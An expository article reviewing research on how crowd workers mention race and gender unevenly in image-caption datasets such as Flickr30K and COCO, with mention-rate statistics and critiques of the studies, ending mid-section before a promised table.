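# Unequal Mention of Race and Gender in Image Captions

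## Caption datasets, marked groups and unmarked defaults

People who describe photographs in English tend to mention race when the person pictured is Black or Asian and omit it when the person is white. They also treat gender unevenly, but in different ways, because most everyday English nouns for people indicate gender. Researchers train captioning models, which write a sentence about an image, on large collections of human captions. Blind people rely on these models to find out who is in a photograph.

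One photograph might be captioned "a man reading" and another "a Black man reading". A listener who cannot see the photographs learns the man's race only from the second caption. But a listener who has heard many captions knows that hardly anyone writes "a white man reading", and will probably picture a white man on hearing the first. Neither caption is inaccurate, and the imbalance becomes visible only when someone compares many captions.

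### How workers wrote the captions

In 2018, the two major datasets for training and evaluating captioning systems were Flickr30K and COCO (Common Objects in Context), according to *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018). Both pair each image with five captions written by crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Flickr30K has 158,915 captions for 31,783 images, mostly of people in everyday activities. Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, describe it as an extension of Flickr8K, an earlier set of about 8,000 images. COCO is much larger: *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reported 1,026,459 captions, with over one and a half million planned.

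Researchers paid for new captions even though the web already had plenty. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), who built Flickr8K, explain why in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, using the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims that speakers say what is relevant and no more than they need to. People write ordinary captions for readers who can see the picture, so they supply what the picture lacks, such as names and places, and skip the obvious. A program needs those obvious details to learn what things look like. Hodosh and colleagues therefore showed workers photographs without any context and asked them to describe the people, objects, scenes and activities in them.

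The online appendix by Hodosh and colleagues reproduces the task shown to workers. Workers first had to pass a test of spelling, grammar and judgement. In the judgement part, a good description is explicit about the prominent entities, makes no unfounded assumptions about what is occurring, and covers only what appears in the image. Workers then described five images, each in "one complete but simple sentence" of under 100 characters. The graded examples on the task page are all about a dog. "The dog is wearing a red sombrero" gets the top grade. "The dog is angry because he is hungry" fails because it speculates, and "The dog" fails because it would fit any image of any dog. Workers later captioned about 15,000 more Flickr images under similar guidelines, according to *Sentence Based Image Description* (2013).

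Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote COCO's captions under seven instructions. They were to describe all the important parts of the scene and no unimportant details, to leave out past and future events, imagined speech and proper names, to avoid opening with "There is", and to write at least eight words. COCO has no general rule against unfounded assumptions, although its bans on past events, future events and imagined speech exclude some of them.

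Neither set of instructions contains a rule on race or gender. Both invented captions would satisfy the Flickr rules, since both are short and free of speculation. The rules restrict what workers may add without evidence, but give little help in choosing which of the many visible details to mention. COCO's workers had to decide for themselves whether a person's race was an important part of the scene or an unimportant detail. The closest thing to guidance on describing people is in the Flickr8K qualification test, where the plainly better sentences include "a man in a hat", "two smiling guys" and "a smiling man wearing glasses". All three mention gender but not race, so a worker who copied that pattern would not have written "a Black man".

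Van Miltenburg and colleagues also point out that the guidelines didn't make clear to workers how the descriptions would be used or who would read them. Speakers adapt to their audience, and *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) lists this as one of six influences on captions. Someone describing a family photograph to a blind friend has different reasons to mention race than someone tagging stock pictures for a search engine, and the crowd workers were given neither purpose.

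Workers did have a reason to add detail. "A man reading" is five words short of COCO's minimum, and the Flickr examples penalise descriptions that are too general. In their 2017 comparison, van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers given a dull picture may mention ethnicity or skin colour because they fear a vague caption will be rejected, but they did not test this. Even if the suggestion is right, it explains only why race words appear at all, since a worker short of material could just as easily write "white".

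Julia Hockenmaier, who led the work on Flickr30K, told Motherboard that her group wanted factual descriptions. She also said she would not be surprised if some captions conveyed racial or gender stereotypes, though nobody had intended this. These statements are compatible because a dataset's captions can all be true and still be uneven in which facts they mention.

### Markedness and reporting bias

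Linguists use the term markedness for this kind of asymmetry, in which one category gets an explicit label and its counterpart does not. The unmarked category is the default, the one readers are expected to assume when a text doesn't specify. The idea comes from grammar, where most English plural nouns are marked with an ending and the singular is left unmarked. Van Miltenburg and colleagues apply the concept to captions, citing the linguist Roman Jakobson. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces its spread beyond grammar through the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss in 1963 to Linda Waugh, who extended it to social categories in 1982. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the unmarked default for gender, and that American texts usually refer to white people without mentioning race but often label the race of everyone else.

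It is less clear why one group rather than another becomes the default. One explanation is that people do not mention what they see all the time. van Miltenburg and colleagues report an example from researchers who collected Chinese captions for Flickr8K images. English-speaking workers had described a woman with a camera as "Asian", while Chinese workers described her as "middle-aged". The researchers guessed that Asian faces are too common to stand out to Chinese viewers. In a Japanese pilot on COCO images, most of which come from Europe and the United States, workers kept writing "foreign" and "overseas" until the researchers changed the guidelines to forbid it. These are anecdotes, and the first concerns a single photograph, but they fit the view that the default depends on the speaker. The Japanese case also suggests that explicit instructions can change what workers mention.

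Frequency explains gender labels less well, because women are about half the population and so rarity cannot be what makes "male" the default. Cheng and colleagues instead tie markedness to power, arguing that dominant groups go unlabelled whatever their numbers. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) takes a third account, based on expectation, from the communication researcher Camiel Beukeboom. In this account, speakers make an extra effort, often by adding an adjective, to mark a person who departs from what they expect of a role. This explains "female surgeon" but also "male nurse", where the man is marked. For race in American captions, the three accounts mostly make the same predictions, because white people are the majority, the dominant group and, in many roles, the expected one. Captions from one country will therefore rarely distinguish between the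 accounts.

Reporting bias, a broader notion than markedness, is the difference between what is visible in an image and what people choose to say about it. Most of it is harmless. Van Miltenburg discusses a photograph of a man and a woman facing each other in a room with two soap dispensers. All five workers described the people, and none mentioned the dispensers. Another worker noted that a boy was eating pie "without utensils", though few people would mention a fork if he were using one. *Men Also Like Shopping* cites work on image collections by Misra and colleagues, and earlier work on text by Gordon and Van Durme, as research on biases that enter when people collect data. Misra and colleagues also built a model that separates what is visible in an image from what people mention. Markedness is the special case in which people omit an attribute more often for some of its categories than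 for others. If captions omit race mainly for white people, a caption that doesn't mention race begins to suggest that the person is white.

Evidence for any of this has to come from rates of mention across many captions, because a single caption cannot establish it. As van Miltenburg notes, a worker who writes "a girls basketball game" may hold no view about who usually plays basketball and may just be giving a helpful detail.

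### Mention rate and mention gap

For a group g, the mention rate is the share of captions that name the attribute, among captions of people whom an observer perceives as belonging to g:

m(g) = P(attribute named | person perceived as g)

The definition refers to perception because nobody in the process knows how the person in the photograph identifies. Van Miltenburg and colleagues stress that labels can be consistent without being true, so workers may agree about someone's race and still be wrong.

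The mention gap compares two groups, either as a difference, m(a) − m(b), or as a ratio, m(a) / m(b). Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions name race for 30% of people perceived as Black and 1% of people perceived as white. The difference is 29 percentage points and the ratio is 30. If a new instruction halved both rates, the difference would fall to 14.5 points and the ratio would stay at 30. The difference reflects how many captions are affected, while the ratio shows only how many times more often race is named for one group than for the other. The ratio also becomes unstable as the lower rate approaches zero, and is undefined if m(b) is zero. A gap is hard to interpret without the two rates, since a difference of zero could mean that captions name everyone's race or nobody's.

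Chen and colleagues defined a very similar quantity when studying how much COCO's workers agreed on words. They used p for the probability that a worker uses a word given that the corresponding thing is in the image, and q for the probability that the thing is in the image. The value of p is high for "elephant" and low for "bright". With k captions per image, the expected number of captions per image containing the word is k × p × q.

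Raw word counts mislead because they depend on that product. Keep the invented rates above and suppose that 80% of a dataset's images show a white person and 6% a Black person. A race word for a white person then appears in 0.8% of captions (0.80 × 0.01) and one for a Black person in 1.8% (0.06 × 0.30). Someone counting words would find "Black" more than twice as often as "white" and might conclude that the dataset shows more Black people than white people, when white people appear in about thirteen times as many images. Here q measures how often a group appears in the images and p how often captions name the group when it does, and a dataset can do well on either while failing on the other.

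A mention rate also does not measure accuracy. Van Miltenburg found Flickr30K captions that call dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the photograph comes from the United States, and others that describe people who look Asian as Chinese or Japanese. These captions count as mentions because the worker named an ethnicity, but the image cannot support the guess. Encouraging such guesses to raise a mention rate would close a gap but make the captions worse.

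The captions that omit a person's group matter most for measuring m(g), but the captions alone do not show which group was omitted. The model of Chen and colleagues can estimate the rate without labelled images if workers use a word only when the thing is present, and if they do so with the same probability p for every image. Once one worker has used the word, the chance that another does too is then p, so agreement between workers gives the rate. But race words for white people could easily cluster in a few pictures, for instance where a white and a Black person stand side by side. Suppose that workers never use a race word for 98 of 100 images of white people, and that half of them use one for each of the other two. The true mention rate is 1%, but the estimate from agreement between workers would be 50%.

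Calculating how often captions mention race requires labels that do not depend on the captions. If a researcher looks only at images where at least one of the five captions contains a race word, no image can have a mention rate below 20%, so van Miltenburg calls the result an upper bound. Van Miltenburg then sorted by hand all 697 images whose captions contain the word "baby", whether or not the captions mentioned race.

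### Race words and gendered nouns

The same formula applies to race and gender, but English treats the two differently. In their taxonomy of how Flickr30K workers refer to people, van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote a small grammar in which a label consists of one or more modifiers followed by a gendered noun such as "man" or "girl". Ethnicity is one of 20 categories, most of them modifiers, alongside age, hair, clothing and mood. Delete the modifier from "Asian woman" and a perfectly ordinary phrase remains. Delete the noun and the phrase collapses. (They had selected labels that end in gendered nouns, so the grammar describes how such labels work and gives no estimate of how often workers avoid them.)

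Leaving out race therefore takes no effort, but leaving out gender means finding another noun, such as "person", "child", or a word for what someone is doing. Workers sometimes do this. Hodosh and colleagues print five captions for one photograph of a cyclist on a ramp. Three begin with "A man", which names gender by the definition above, and the other two use "Bike rider" and "Bmx biker". None of the five names race.

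A neutral noun would often have avoided the risk of getting someone's gender wrong. In the separate instructions that Hodosh and colleagues gave to people rating captions, "two people" is as good a description of a couple as "man and woman", whereas "woman" for a male guitarist is a moderate error. Yet "A man" was the most common opening in the English captions that van Miltenburg and colleagues examined in 2017, at 760 of 5,070. Captions with neutral nouns can still mention gender through a pronoun, as when one caption for the pair in the room with the soap dispensers described a worker "being scolded by her boss". Hair colour can indicate race indirectly, since "blonde" or "brunette" usually suggests a white person, and researchers have to decide whether to count such words as mentions of race.

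Workers who give race no thought would be expected to mention it rarely, so the informative captions are those where somebody added a word for it. With gender, the default is to mention it. Mention rates can be high and nearly equal for women and men even though people still picture a man when they read "surgeon" and call a woman in the same job a "female surgeon".

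## How human annotators mention race

While looking through pictures of babies in Flickr30K, Van Miltenburg noticed that annotators seemed to mention a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. Babies are a good test case because they have no job or social role that an annotator might find surprising for someone of their race.

### How often captions name race

To check the impression, van Miltenburg searched the captions for "baby" directly preceded by "Asian", "white", "black", "African-American" or a word ending in "skinned". The search returned 14 images, but in two of them "white" described a baby stroller, which left 12. Van Miltenburg then counted how many of the five captions for each remaining image mentioned race in any wording, including phrases the search didn't cover, such as "Asian girl".

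The denominators come from the 697 "baby" images that van Miltenburg sorted by hand. Of these, 504 showed white babies, 66 showed Asian babies, 36 showed Black babies, 73 showed no baby, and 18 fitted none of these groups. The table combines the two steps, and its last column gives the mention rate as a share of all captions, with five captions per image.

| Perceived race of baby | Images | Images with a race marker | Share of images | Captions with a race marker | Share of captions |
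|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 0.2% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% | 9 | 2.7% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% | 8 | 4.4% |

Workers mentioned race about 11 times as often for Black babies as for white babies, and between four and five times as often for Asian babies, when counted by image. When counted by caption, the ratios are about 22 for Black babies and 14 for Asian babies.

Van Miltenburg's paper gives different averages of 60% for Asian babies, 40% for Black babies and 20% for white babies. These are the average shares of the five workers per image who mentioned race, counting only the 12 images where at least one did. The Asian figure comes from three images in which two, three and four workers used a marker, or nine captions out of 15. The white figure is the lowest possible, because each of the five images had exactly one such caption. The averages therefore measure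 how far workers agree once one of them has mentioned race. Because they exclude the 499 images of white babies in which the search found no marker, they show a threefold gap between Asian and white babies instead of a fourteenfold one. They also rank Asian babies above Black babies, the reverse of the order in the table.

With only 12 marked images, neither order between those two groups means much. The evidence for a difference between Black and white babies is stronger. If the nine marked images in those groups had been distributed at random among all 540, the chance of four or more showing a Black baby would have been about 1 in 600. The same calculation for Asian and white babies gives about 1 in 18, which is weak evidence on its own.

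The search pattern was also narrow. It would miss an image captioned "Chinese baby", "Asian infant" or "baby with dark skin" unless another worker used one of the listed phrases, so all the rates are probably too low, by an unknown amount for each group. Van Miltenburg also counted captions that mentioned the mother's race, such as one about an Asian woman holding a baby girl. This inflated the number of captions counted for two of the three Asian images, but not the number of images, because the search returned only images where at least one caption had the race word directly before "baby".

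Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, searched the human captions in the 2014 training set of COCO, which has far more captions, for words including "white", "Caucasian", "Black", "African", "Asian", "Latina", "Hispanic", "Native" and "Indigenous". They read the captions with ambiguous words by hand to exclude cases like the white stroller. They estimate that workers used a racial descriptor 0.03% of the time for people who appear white and 0.54% of the time for people who appear Black.

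The two rates differ by about half a percentage point, and their ratio is 18. Because the lower rate has only one significant digit, rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere between about 15 and 22. In both groups, workers left race out more than 99% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues extrapolated the denominators. They had labels for perceived skin tone only for people in the validation set, a separate part of COCO, and assumed that the training images had the same make-up. In the validation set, lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people about 7.5 to one. If those proportions supplied the denominators, a ratio of 18 implies that the training captions contain somewhat more than twice as many descriptors for Black people as for white people. The gap would then disappear only if darker-skinned people outnumbered lighter-skinned people by that same factor in the training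 images, the reverse of what the validation images show. The assumption could easily distort the exact ratio, but it is unlikely to have produced the gap.

Skin tone is a looser match for race. Many people with light skin are Asian or Latino, and counting them as white would understate the rate for white people. The word list also omits slurs, phrases like "dark-skinned", and nationalities, although "Japanese" alone occurs 69 times in the training captions. Zhao and colleagues searched for slurs separately with a list of profane words, which matched 0.40% of the training captions. They report that the matches include racial slurs, but not how many.

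Captions of the Flickr30K baby images were roughly eight times as likely to name a Black person's race as captions in COCO. This difference is little evidence about the two groups of workers, because the search methods differ and Flickr30K consists mostly of pictures of people, while a COCO caption may be mainly about a bus or a pizza. The ratios between Black and white people are closer, at 22 in Flickr30K and 18 in COCO, but this is partly luck, since one more caption marking a baby as white would have brought the Flickr30K ratio below 19.

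### When workers call someone white

Both counts come from English captions, so the pattern could be a habit of English speakers or of one pool of workers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing English, German and Dutch captions for the same 1,014 Flickr30K images, with 5,070 captions in each language. The German captions already existed. For the Dutch ones, they recruited workers in the Netherlands and kept the task as close as they could to the original. Using the same images meant that differences between the languages could not be due to what the pictures show.

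In all three languages, workers often used words such as "black", "dark-skinned", "Asian" or "Chinese" for people who were not white. Dutch and German workers called someone white only to distinguish that person from someone of another ethnicity in the same image. The English captions followed the same pattern, with five exceptions in which a worker called someone white although nobody of another ethnicity was in the image.

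Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers who do write "white" want to keep their modifiers consistent. When a sentence already contains "a Black man", describing the other person as just "a man" sounds incomplete, so the worker writes "a white man". If so, workers have no reason to use "white" when describing a white person alone.

COCO partly supports this. In 26.9% of the cases where a caption described someone as white, the same caption also mentioned a person of another race. That share is far below the near-total one in Flickr30K, but the two studies used different tests. Van Miltenburg and colleagues asked whether someone of another ethnicity was in the image, while Zhao and colleagues asked whether the caption mentioned such a person. If a worker writes "a white man throws a frisbee" about a game between a white man and a Black man, the caption meets only the first test.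 Zhao and colleagues also give no matching share for descriptions of Black people, so their figure cannot establish that contrast matters more for "white" than for "Black".

Workers writing in English and German used ethnic markers slightly more often than those writing in Dutch. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn against concluding that Americans and Germans are more racist. Only 72 people wrote the full Dutch collection, which covers about twice as many images as the comparison, and they averaged 140 captions each, so the habits of a few prolific workers could account for the small difference.

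The comparison counts the images in which workers used a marker, but not how many white, Black or Asian people the 1,014 images show, so it cannot give mention rates. Its main contribution is to rule out a quirk of English as the explanation for the pattern. It cannot show that the pattern is universal, because Dutch, English and German are closely related and the workers lived in countries with similar majorities. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite populations that are 75% white in the United States, 77% Dutch or Frisian in the Netherlands and 80% German in Germany. The last two figures describe origin, because the Dutch and German statistical offices do not record ethnicity.

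### What prompts a race word

Clothing explains some of the markers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that workers often named ethnicity when people wore traditional dress, and their examples include dancers from South-East Asia and Scotsmen in kilts. Such clothes are meant to show membership of a group, so a worker who mentions the group is describing something visible. The kilt example also shows that white people can receive an ethnic label when they wear traditional dress. If Flickr30K contains more Asian people than white people in traditional dress, clothing would explain part of the gap.

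Everyday photographs cannot show how large that part is, because clothing, setting and activity vary along with race. *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) removed that variation by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. The people pictured had reported their own race and gender. Crowd workers in the United States and India each described the "content" of an image with ten labels of one or two words, and every portrait received three such descriptions from each country.

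The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one label for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, which Otterbacher and colleagues grouped together. The shares are much higher than in COCO or Flickr30K because workers had ten labels to fill, which gave them many more chances to mention race than a single sentence would.

| Person pictured | Workers in the United States | Workers in India |
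|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 62% | 62% |
| Asian men | 58% | 51% |
| Black men | 42% | 44% |
| Black women | 40% | 35% |
| White men | 39% | 29% |
| White women | 28% | 30% |
| Latina women | 39% | 29% |
| Latino men | 31% | 31% |

Otterbacher and colleagues tested the differences between groups on the pooled data from both countries. Workers mentioned race more often for Asian women and men than for any other group. They also mentioned it more often for Black men than for white people and Latino men. How often they mentioned it for Black women did not differ significantly from how often they did for white people.

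Neither traditional dress nor surprise at seeing someone in an unexpected role can fully explain the gap, because a clear gap remains in portraits where everyone wears the same T-shirt and no roles are shown. Both may still add to the gap in ordinary photographs.

The portraits also help test van Miltenburg and colleagues' idea that workers mention ethnicity because a dull picture leaves them little else to say. All 597 portraits are about equally dull, and asking for ten labels puts workers under pressure to find more to say. If this pressure produced the gap, the gap should be small in the first label, before workers have run out of things to say, and grow in later ones. But among the American workers, the first label already named race for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, against 5% of white men and 2% of white women.

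Over the remaining nine labels, the difference between Asian and white men grew from 10 to 19 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 3 to about 1.5. For women, the difference grew from 10 to 34 points and the ratio fell from 6 to about 2.2. Pressure therefore makes workers mention race more often for everyone, including white people, whose race they had seldom mentioned at the start. This helps explain why race comes up at all and why the levels vary so much between tasks, but not why workers think of race sooner for an Asian face.

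Familiarity is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Chinese captions without "Asian" and the Japanese ones with "foreign" fit the idea that workers mention what is unusual to them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found the same behaviour with objects. One Flickr30K image shows the back of a Dutch street organ in a shopping street. All five Dutch workers and two of the German workers identified it, while English-speaking workers described a "strange looking wood trailer" and an "unusual looking vehicle". Workers who add adjectives to objects they rarely see might do something similar with people.

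The evidence about people is weaker. Li and colleagues chose the Chinese example in 2016 to illustrate a difference. The Japanese example is a remark by Miyazaki and Shimizu, also from 2016, about a pilot study in which workers found the pictures as a whole exotic. "Foreign" and "overseas" could have described streets and food as easily as faces, and van Miltenburg and colleagues give no counts for either the pilot or the Chinese captions.

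The Indian workers provide a better test of whether annotators mention race when it is rare where they live, although Otterbacher and colleagues did not design it as one. White people are a small minority in India, so if local rarity explained the pattern, Indian workers should have mentioned race for white faces often, and more often than American workers did. They mentioned it for about 30% of white people, which is less than the American figure for men and almost the same for women. They mentioned the race of Asian people and Black men much more often, in nearly the same order as the Americans, which local rarity does not predict.

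A white default that extends beyond countries where white people are the majority would predict the results from India. Indian workers were labelling in English for a platform with many American clients, and they may have adopted the conventions of English-language media or guessed what a client would want. They also see many white faces on screens, so familiarity could still explain the results if exposure matters more than the local population. The results count against the simplest version of the familiarity account, which is based on the local population, but they don't rule out this broader one.

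Van Miltenburg and colleagues combine the two accounts. They describe white as the unmarked default because white people are the dominant ethnicity in all three countries they studied, and they apply the same reasoning to the Japanese captions, where white people were not the default. The remaining question is whether each country has its own default or whether English speakers share one across countries. The Chinese and Japanese workers wrote in their own languages for local projects, which favours a local default. The Indian workers wrote in English, and their labels favour a default tied to that language. Both could be true, but confirming this would require workers in several countries to describe the same portraits in their own languages and in English.

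If workers treated white as the default and marked everyone else's race, Latino and Latina people should have received more race labels than white people, but overall they did not. The database records how people identify, while the workers saw only a face, so perhaps they took many of these people for white or could not decide on a label. That explanation is less convincing for Black women, who received race labels only slightly more often than white men. In the portraits, the clear asymmetry is between Asian people and everyone else, with a smaller one for Black men. The gap between Black and white people in COCO is proportionally far larger, perhaps partly because a COCO worker wrote one sentence, whereas Otterbacher and colleagues required ten labels.

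Van Miltenburg and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses that still need an experiment. The portraits come closest to one, since they show that a person's appearance is enough to prompt a race word without help from clothes or setting. They don't show why a worker writes "Asian" first. The worker may see Asian faces as departing from an assumed norm, find race the quickest way to tell this person from others, or think the client might want to know.

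### Indirect mentions and wrong guesses

Counting hair colour as a mention of race can change the mention rate considerably. In the photograph of two people near the soap dispensers, two of the five captions describe the woman as "blond" and none uses an ethnic label. The mention rate for this image is therefore 40% if hair colour counts and zero if it doesn't. Leaving such words out lowers the rate for white people in particular, which van Miltenburg and colleagues raise as a caveat to their own result.

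Including them would not necessarily close the gap, because other groups have indirect markers too. The taxonomy of Flickr30K labels by van Miltenburg and colleagues separates ethnicity from hairstyle ("dreadlocked"), clothing ("sari-garbed") and religion ("Hindu"). A consistent count would have to include these terms along with "blond". A worker who writes "a blond girl" rather than "a white girl" is also picking out a visible feature that varies among white people, and may not be thinking about race.

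Zhao and colleagues tested whether COCO captions mark race in subtler, indirect ways. They paired images of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people with similar surroundings, took the 100 most common caption words after removing race words and function words, and trained a classifier to predict from those words which group a caption described. Given one human caption from each group, the classifier would tell which was which about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the captions differ even without race words, but the words that most strongly pointed to a darker-skinned person were "cat", "clock", "tennis", "umbrella" and "pizza", while "train" and "cake" pointed to a lighter-skinned person. These words seem to reflect remaining differences in what the paired photographs show, and they give no sign that workers were using coded terms for race.

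Some explicit mentions have the opposite problem of claiming more than a photograph can support, like the "African-American" labels on pictures from outside the United States. That label was common in the baby images, where workers used it for three of the four Black babies whose race they mentioned. Captions for one of these three also used "African" and "black". When workers mentioned a white baby's race, they wrote only "white" or "fair-skinned", which don't imply a country. Even if every "African-American" in this small set were wrong and van Miltenburg had discarded it, three of the 36 Black babies (8%) would still have a marker, compared with 1% of white babies. Wrong guesses therefore account for only part of the gap.

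Workers also guessed at nationality in the portrait study, where nothing in the picture could have suggested a country. An American worker labelled one Asian man "non-american", although the portraits came from a database collected in the United States. English-speaking workers also used "foreign" as an ethnicity label in Flickr30K. Whether someone is foreign depends on their nationality and on where the photograph was taken, and workers usually knew neither.

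## How human annotators mark gender

In pictures of people playing sports, annotators use a neutral noun such as "surfer" more often for men than for women. They also assign a gender to people whose gender the picture does not show, and they pass judgement on women somewhat more often than on men.

### Names for athletes

When a photograph shows a woman surfing, both "woman" and "surfer" are correct names for her. In *Run Like a Girl!*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) tested whether people choose between such names differently for women and men. They used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 images in which a box marks one person or object. For each image, 36 crowd workers, mostly in the United States, each gave one name for what was in the box.

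Harrison and colleagues selected images where at least one worker had answered "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" and at least one had used a sports name. They counted 16 names as sports names, including "skier", "pitcher" and "tennis player". They dropped images where workers disagreed about gender and analysed 527 images of women and girls and 1,219 of men and boys. For each image, they calculated sports names as a share of all sports and gender names.

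Two of the paper's examples show surfers. For a woman, 16 workers answered "woman" and 14 answered "surfer", so "surfer" made up 47% of the answers. For a man, 24 answered "surfer", six "man", two "boy" and two "person". The paper reports the "surfer" share for the man as 70.5%, which counts "person" among the alternatives. The paper's own definition excludes "person", which makes the share 75%. In two skateboarding images, the corresponding shares are 54% for a girl and 71% for a boy.

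Across all the images, sports names made up 34.9% of the names for women and girls and 46.2% of those for men and boys, so the odds of a sports name were about 1.6 times as high for a male athlete. The share varied a lot between images, with standard deviations of 17 and 19 percentage points, so many women received a higher share of sports names than many men did.

In Harrison and colleagues' study, workers named women by gender 65% of the time and men 54% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. The corresponding ratio for race in COCO is 18. Workers used a sports name for women about a third of the time, and they named men by gender more often than by sport. These results support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that people see a man with a tennis racket as a tennis player and a woman with one as just a woman with a racket.

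Some of the gap may also come from which sports the women and men were playing, because Harrison and colleagues compared all the women with all the men. Five of their 16 names ("baseball player", "batter", "catcher", "pitcher" and "umpire") belong mainly to baseball. If workers readily call anyone who is batting a "batter", and most of the batters in the photographs are men, workers will give men more sports names even if they treat women and men alike. Comparing women and men within each sport would separate the two explanations. The researchers chose the surfers and skateboarders as illustrations, with only one pair for each sport.

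English sports names are mostly neutral, so someone who hears "surfer" has to guess the gender. Van Miltenburg notes that a system interpreting captions would benefit from knowing that "baseball player" probably refers to a man. Men and boys appear in 70% of these sports images in ManyNames, so a sports name would refer to a male athlete 70% of the time even if workers named everyone in the same way. Given the names workers actually chose, the figure is about 75%. By this rough estimate, most of the association between "athlete" and "man" comes from who appears in the pictures, and a little comes from the workers' choice of words. The pictures also overrepresent men compared with actual participation in sport. Harrison and colleagues cite figures of 44% women in American college sports in 2019 and 45% among adults taking part in sport in England in 2020.

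These results may not carry over to captions. A worker who can give only one name has to choose between the person's gender and the sport, while a caption can include both, as in "a woman surfing". But Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that "a man playing basketball" describes what he is doing at the moment, while "male basketball player" describes a lasting fact about him. Harrison and colleagues think it is plausible that their result extends to captions, but they did not test this. If it does, captions would still mention that a woman is surfing, but would call her a surfer less often.

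### Guesses from the setting

Athletes are often far from the camera or covered in equipment, so an annotator may be unable to tell whether "man" or "woman" applies. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, collected COCO images in which annotators used a gendered word anyway. In one, a small figure on a snowboard has an obscured face. Two annotators wrote "woman", one wrote "man", one wrote "guy" and only one wrote "snowboarder". For a young child in a school uniform, two annotators wrote "boy", two wrote "girl" and one wrote "child".

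Such disagreement shows that some workers are guessing, but workers often make the same guess. For a blurry picture of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three workers wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For a picture of someone sitting under a red umbrella by the water, three wrote "woman" and two wrote "person". Bhargava finds nothing in either picture that rules out the other gender, and concludes that workers relied on what they expected of motorcyclists and of people with umbrellas. It seemed to Bhargava that workers guessed "man" much more often than "woman", but Bhargava did not count the guesses because it is hard to separate pictures where the person's gender is unclear from the rest.

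Bhargava counted disagreements about gender in COCO's 2017 training set, using only images where every caption describes one person with exactly one word from a list of male, female and neutral terms. In 615 of these images, at least one worker used a male word and at least one used a female word. The table below compares some of those 615 with images where nobody disagreed, and groups all of them by the gender that most workers named.

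| Words in the five captions | Mostly male words | Mostly female words |
|---|---|---|
| Five for the same gender | 5,058 | 3,012 |
| Four for the same gender, one neutral | 3,199 | 1,345 |
| Four for one gender, one for the other | 47 | 77 |
| Three for one gender, one for the other, one neutral | 77 | 60 |

Bhargava assumes that when four workers out of five agree, they are right. On that assumption, a lone worker called a woman a man in 77 images and a man a woman in 47, although the dataset contains many more images of men. Among images with five gendered words and at least four in agreement, one worker disagreed in 2.5% of those showing women and 0.9% of those showing men. Among images with one neutral word, the rates were 4.3% for women and 2.4% for men.

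Images with four female words and one male word outnumber those with the reverse split, which suggests that some workers wrote "man" for people whom others could recognise as women. If the only cause were unclear pictures, and workers leaned towards "man" when they could not tell, the reverse split should be more common. One of Bhargava's examples shows a woman in a wetsuit carrying a surfboard. Bhargava considers her gender obvious, but two of the five workers called her a man.

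These mistakes are rare, and counts of disagreement miss every picture where the workers made the same guess. *REVISE* (2020) presents a tool for finding biases in image datasets, and one of its measures looks for such pictures without relying on disagreement. It selects images where an annotator probably could not see the person's gender, either because the person covers fewer than 1,000 pixels or because face-detection software finds no face in the image. In COCO, 77% of these images had a male label. In a random sample of 100,000 images from OpenImages, another large collection, the share was 69%.

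The 77% may partly reflect the make-up of COCO, which shows more men than women. Zhao and colleagues paid workers to judge the gender of 28,315 people in COCO's validation images, and the workers labelled 47.4% male and 23.7% female. Men therefore made up two thirds of the people who received a gender, and they made up 65% of the images in the first two rows of Bhargava's table. If unclear figures have the same make-up, about 67% of them would be men, and the default would account for only the remaining ten percentage points or so.

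Even that difference is uncertain. When someone is photographed from behind, their hair, build or clothes may still suggest a gender. Men could also be more common among small, distant figures than among people close to the camera, for instance if many of those figures are motorcyclists. *REVISE* reports that, among the unclear figures, male labels outnumber female ones by 4.5 to one in outdoor transport scenes, 2.9 to one in sports fields and parks, and 1.2 to one in shopping and dining scenes. Workers would produce these differences by guessing from the setting, but also by labeling accurately if more men ride motorcycles and more women go shopping.

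The evidence that workers guess people's gender is stronger than the evidence about which gender they tend to guess. Zhao and colleagues let workers answer "unsure", and a majority did so for 26.6% of the people, even though the researchers had already excluded anyone too small in the frame. The researchers also judged that 32.3% of the images that earlier researchers had labelled male or female from the captions could not reliably be given a single gender label, either because the person was too small or because people of different genders were present. Workers disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces, and people who depart from gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

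Caption writers could have expressed the same doubt by writing "person", and neither set of caption instructions forbade it. But they were never asked whether they could tell someone's gender. Because "man" and "woman" are the ordinary words for adults, a worker who writes "a man on a motorcycle" may not notice that they are guessing.

### Looks, hair and jobs

One of the workers who recognised the person with the surfboard as a woman called her a "sexy lady". Comments like this can also treat women and men differently, even when captions mention everyone's gender. Flickr30K contains many words for attractiveness, such as "pretty", "hot" and "handsome", but van Miltenburg and colleagues did not count how often workers used them for women and for men.

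The portrait study provides such a comparison. Otterbacher and colleagues sorted the workers' labels by theme as well as by race. They counted labels such as "girl" or "masculinity" as mentions of gender, and labels such as "beautiful", "nice" or "normal" as judgements. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one label of each kind.

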